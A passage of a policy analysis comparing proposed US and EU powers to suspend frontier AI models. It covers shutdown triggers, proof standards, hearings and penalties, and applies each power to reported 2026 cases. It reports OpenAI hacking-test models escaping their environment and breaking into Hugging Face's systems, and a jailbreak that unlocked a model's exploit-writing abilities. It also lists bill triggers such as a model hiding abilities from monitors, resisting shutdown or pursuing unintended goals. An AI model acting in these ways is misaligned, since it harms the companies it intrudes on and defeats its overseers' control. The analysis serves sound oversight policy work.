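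Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of these ways:

- It helps someone create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
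- It carries out a cyberattack or commits an act such as assault or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing. The order would bind the developer on receipt and last up to 45 days.

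A final order requires a written finding and the facts that support it. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed.

A developer could apply for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Commerce would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that the evidence supported the order. But the Secretary would be ruling on their own provisional order, and no court could review it until a final order followed, unless the developer claimed the law itself was unconstitutional.

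#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. The agency would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its customers to an earlier version.

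The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
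- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the Secretary to state what would end it.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

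Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have "legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and as large as the FRONTIER Act requires, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

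To suspend a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal judge in Washington and make a detailed case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

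#### Where the American texts stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill-tracking page. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to be reintroduced.

Anthropic's draft is further from becoming law, because no member of Congress is known to have introduced it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been negotiating another bill. Semafor called it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, but its text was not public at the time.

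### The powers compared

| | EU Article 93 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent risk of the same size, from fewer causes |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
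| Proof | No fixed standard | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Determination that the incident occurred | Commerce must persuade the judge |
| Hearing | Normally first, with at least ten working days' notice | Normally first, but afterwards in an emergency | Afterwards, by written petition | In court, before the order |
| Duration | No fixed end | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No fixed end | For the judge to set |
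| Appeal | EU courts | Federal court, after a final order | D.C. Circuit | Ordinary federal appeal |
| Penalty | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | Contempt of court |
| Models used only inside the company | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Apparently covered |

The American texts also differ in which companies they cover. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not it earns anything. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A laboratory that kept a dangerous model to itself would fall outside the Kill Switch Act, even if the model was more capable than any on sale.

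Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but not lower it. The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft, Anthropic (2026), suggests a threshold a tenth as high. It also warns that dangerous models may need less computing in future. If so, testing what a model can do might work better than measuring how much computing went into it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack by prompting them to pursue complex attacks. The models broke out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face announced the break-in, and several days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that one was a GPT model and the other was unreleased. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented"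 and said it was strengthening the protections around its tests.

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. In August Lieu cited hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass it that year (CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). However, the bill might not have applied to the incident that drew attention to it.

The Kill Switch Act counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. Homeland Security could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the models reached a real company's systems. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" doesn't require a controlled environment, and that the break-in happened during a test.

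Even if Homeland Security won that argument, it would still have to show that the incident was one of the four listed kinds. The damage was apparently far below $100 million. OpenAI had told the models to hack, so it is debatable whether they were pursuing an unintended goal or the intended goal against the wrong target. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion before they knew about the case.

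The FRONTIER Act fits better because its emergency power covers development and internal use, with no exception for tests. The break-in did not cause a catastrophe, but the Secretary could have argued that models able to escape and attack a company posed a present risk of one. OpenAI would also have had to report the loss of control to the government, regardless of the damage.

Section 8 allows an order to depend on particular safeguards, so the Secretary could have stopped OpenAI from running hacking tests until the company had isolated the test environment from the internet, without switching off ChatGPT.

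Anthropic's draft would have let Commerce ask a judge for a similar order, but Commerce would have had to prove that the incident, which had caused no catastrophe, posed an imminent risk of one. Hashim does credit the draft's provisions on containment failure, which could help prevent such an escape. The Commission could not have used Article 93, because the incident happened a few weeks before that power took effect.

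### Applying each power to the June order

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a second test of the four powers, if we assume that each had been in force at the time. Commerce sent its letter on 12 June, the day after Amazon reported the jailbreak.

| Power | Could the government have issued the order? | Earliest date | Likely end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 93 | Possibly, but only for the EU | 12 June if urgent, otherwise about 26 June | An agreement to improve the safeguards |
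| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a provisional order | 12 June | When Commerce accepted the new safeguards, or by 27 July without a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Perhaps, but unlikely on the public evidence | Between 15 and 29 June, judging by other cases | When the judge was satisfied |

#### Under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary could have acted as fast as Lutnick did. Fable 5 had written code to exploit a software flaw, and officials believed the jailbreak had unlocked much greater abilities. That could have supported a preliminary determination that the model might help create a cyber weapon. The order could have covered everyone directly, so Commerce would not have had to use a rule about foreigners to stop Americans.

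Anthropic's main defence would have been that other models could do the same. The FRONTIER Act makes this defence harder to judge than it should be. For weapons, the Act counts only assistance that "is not publicly available". Anthropic could rely on that wording because a Chinese model that anyone could use had reproduced the results. Commerce could answer with a separate exclusion for public information, which applies only if people can get the information from something other than an AI model of this type.

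A provisional order served on 12 June would have lasted until 27 July at the latest. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 15 June, the Secretary would have had until 15 July to decide. Unless the Secretary issued a final order, the suspension would have ended within a week of that decision. A final order issued on 15 July could have kept the models suspended until 13 October.

The suspension would probably have ended at about the same time anyway. Anthropic announced its new classifier on 30 June. If the order had named a classifier as the repair, Commerce would have had to lift the order once the classifier met the stated conditions. It would have had up to 14 days to answer a request to lift the order, but it could have answered at once.

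Still, no judge would have examined the evidence in time. Anthropic could not have reached a judge sooner by skipping the hearing, because the Secretary did not have to issue a final order before the 45 days ran out. A purpose-built law would have removed the doubt about Commerce's powers, but it would not have provided early judicial review.

#### Under the other texts

The Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to jailbreaks. Fable 5 was responding to a user who had bypassed its safeguards, and the known example came from Amazon's researchers, whose work looks like the testing that the bill excludes. If criminals had used the same jailbreak to cause $100 million in damage, Homeland Security might have had an incident that qualified under the bill, but it would still have had to show that the model's own conduct caused the damage.

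Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have needed to show a judge that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The public evidence fell well short of that, although the government may have had more. A court in California took three days to lock one ChatGPT account, and Judge Lin took 17 days to block the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A ruling 17 days after 12 June would have come on 29 June, the day before Anthropic announced its repair.

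Article 93 requires ten working days' notice, which would have delayed a European withdrawal until about 26 June unless the Commission treated the case as urgent. Anthropic could then have geo-blocked the EU and left the models running elsewhere.

#### Could Commerce have sent the same letter anyway?

Older powers may remain available after a law creates a new one. The FRONTIER Act would address this by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way for that reason would be unenforceable.

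This rule has a gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. If Commerce gave that reason again, it could argue that section 8 did not apply because the letter was about exports, not catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to prove that the stated reason was not the real one, which usually takes longer than 18 days.

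Anthropic's draft may leave a wider gap, because it bars every department except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce sent the June letter. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said that the draft does not replace export controls. If he is right, the draft might not have prevented the order that harmed Anthropic most.

### Holding a model back before release

A government can avoid some of these problems by acting before the public has the model. When OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the White House's request, no business had to switch to a weaker model overnight, and there were no established users to look for a VPN to keep their access.

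A limited release also gives the partners time to repair flaws that the model finds before attackers have access to the model. If the government or the company discovers a weak safeguard during that time, the company can fix it without withdrawing a public product.

Testing before release does not remove the need for an emergency power. The government had reportedly tested Fable 5 and approved its release, yet Amazon found a jailbreak within two days. A small group of partners will also try fewer things than millions of users. Withholding a model from the public does not guarantee containment either. One of the models that escaped in the Hugging Face incident had not been publicly released, but it still reached other companies' systems.

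The request to OpenAI had the same legal weakness as the June letter, and even less was put in writing. The White House published no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet and no deadline for deciding. Because OpenAI agreed, there was no order for a court to review. A company that fears an export letter may find it hard to refuse such a request, even if officials say it can.

In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who warns that requiring approval before release would slow deployment and raise barriers for new companies. That requirement would burden every release, including safe ones, whereas an emergency order affects only the model that worries the government. A sensible law could combine a short, published testing period for the most capable models with an emergency power for dangers the tests miss.

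### How much proof, and who should judge it

#### A fast order with little proof

The case for acting quickly is that suspending a safe model deprives customers of it for a few weeks, while leaving a dangerous one running may allow an attack that kills people or causes damage no later order can repair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, concludes that suspending a model has to be a "take it down first and we argue about it later" decision. He points out that the government already acts this way, but without rules.

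The argument can be written as a comparison. A suspension is worth its cost if

p × s × H > C

where p is the chance that the model would otherwise cause the harm, s is the share of that harm the suspension would prevent, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the suspension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspension costs $200 million and would prevent half of a $20 billion attack. It is then worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 2 per cent. No court would normally call that proof.

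The share of the harm that a suspension would prevent matters as much as the size of the harm. If attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, the suspension might prevent only 5 per cent of the damage, and the chance of an attack would have to exceed 20 per cent to justify it. It therefore mattered whether weaker models could repeat what Fable 5 had done. A fast power should require little proof that an attack is coming, but the government should at least check whether suspending this model would stop it.

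#### A judge's approval first

Cimino, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the power to halt a model is "substantial" and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly, as they can when a workplace is dangerous, but still apply a meaningful standard.

The best support for this view is that a provider may settle before any judge sees the evidence, as Anthropic did in June. If the government needs approval first, a judge sees the evidence in every case. Officials also have to write down their reasons before they act, which makes it harder to invent better ones later.

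Mowshowitz answers that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison for irreversible harm. He also notes that American workplace law already lets a judge issue a temporary order, lasting no more than five days, without hearing the employer. This suggests a way to meet both concerns. A judge on call could read a short application within hours and hold a proper hearing later in the week.

Anthropic's draft is less suited to an emergency. Commerce would have to make a detailed case, which might depend on evaluators whom the AI company had chosen and paid. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks, because the draft sets no licensing standards for them. A judge who owes the government no deference would need good evidence, and the best evidence might come from these evaluators, who have a reason to be lenient.

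#### No power at all

Opponents of an emergency power can point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A federal judge found that officials had called the company a security risk to punish it for criticising them. An administration willing to do that could also claim that a rival's model was about to cause a catastrophe, or threaten to make that claim. The threat may be enough to obtain promises that no court will review, like those Anthropic made in June.

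The critic quoted in Mowshowitz calls this kind of executive authority "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". A minister who can remove a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people can use that power to cut off a source of information shortly before an election. Some voters would suspect that motive even if the danger was real.

The weakness of this position is that the government can act without a new law. In June it stopped two models within a day without a purpose-built power. A law can make misuse harder by closing other routes and requiring reasons, an end date and review. But if it gives an official a clear power and prevents judges from intervening, as section 8 does for the first 45 days, it can make misuse easier.

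A workable compromise would let a minister suspend a model at once on limited evidence, but end the order after about a week unless a judge confirmed it. The judge would then ask only whether the evidence was real and whether the law covered the danger. The government would need stronger proof to keep the model off for months. This would still allow an urgent suspension like the one in June, but a judge would see the evidence well before the provider had to choose between a settlement and weeks of lost business.

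### A drafting checklist

- **Name the real danger.** Commerce feared a weak safeguard but wrote an order about foreigners, which raised doubts about its legal basis and cut off Americans too.
- **Cover tests and internal use.** The models that entered Hugging Face's systems were in a test, and one of them was unreleased.
- **Allow partial orders, with a fallback.** The Amsterdam court banned one use of Grok and barred the chatbot from X if xAI did not comply.
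- **Prepare the list of exempt users in advance.** Organisations that Commerce later trusted with Mythos 5 first lost it for two weeks.
- **Leave safe older models running.** Notion kept its AI assistants working in June because it could switch to Opus 4.8.
- **State what will end the order.** The Garante gave OpenAI nine conditions with deadlines, while Lutnick's first letter gave Anthropic none.
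- **Test the repair before restoring access.** Malaysia accepted X's assurances about Grok, but a Dutch charity later showed that a promise of better safeguards was not enough.
- **Set an early end date.** France's highest administrative court annulled the TikTok block in New Caledonia partly because the prime minister had not set one.
- **Bring in a judge within days.** Anthropic had its models back before any court ruled on the export order.
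- **Write down the evidence before acting.** The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic came after officials had announced their measures, which helped the company in court.
- **Close other legal routes.** The Pentagon's restrictions outlasted a defeat in California because it had also used a second law.
- **Make refusal expensive, and plan for it.** Daily fines did not move X in Brazil, but losing its users there did.
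- **Include the companies that resell the model.** Amazon's cloud customers lost Fable 5 only after Anthropic asked Amazon to cut them off.
- **Protect users' records.** Doubao kept old conversations available for three months after the new Chinese rules took effect, while Qwen closed access on the day they did.
- **Do not rely on recalling published weights.** Stable Diffusion 1.5 was soon back on Hugging Face after Runway deleted it, so a government has to act before release if the weights themselves are dangerous.
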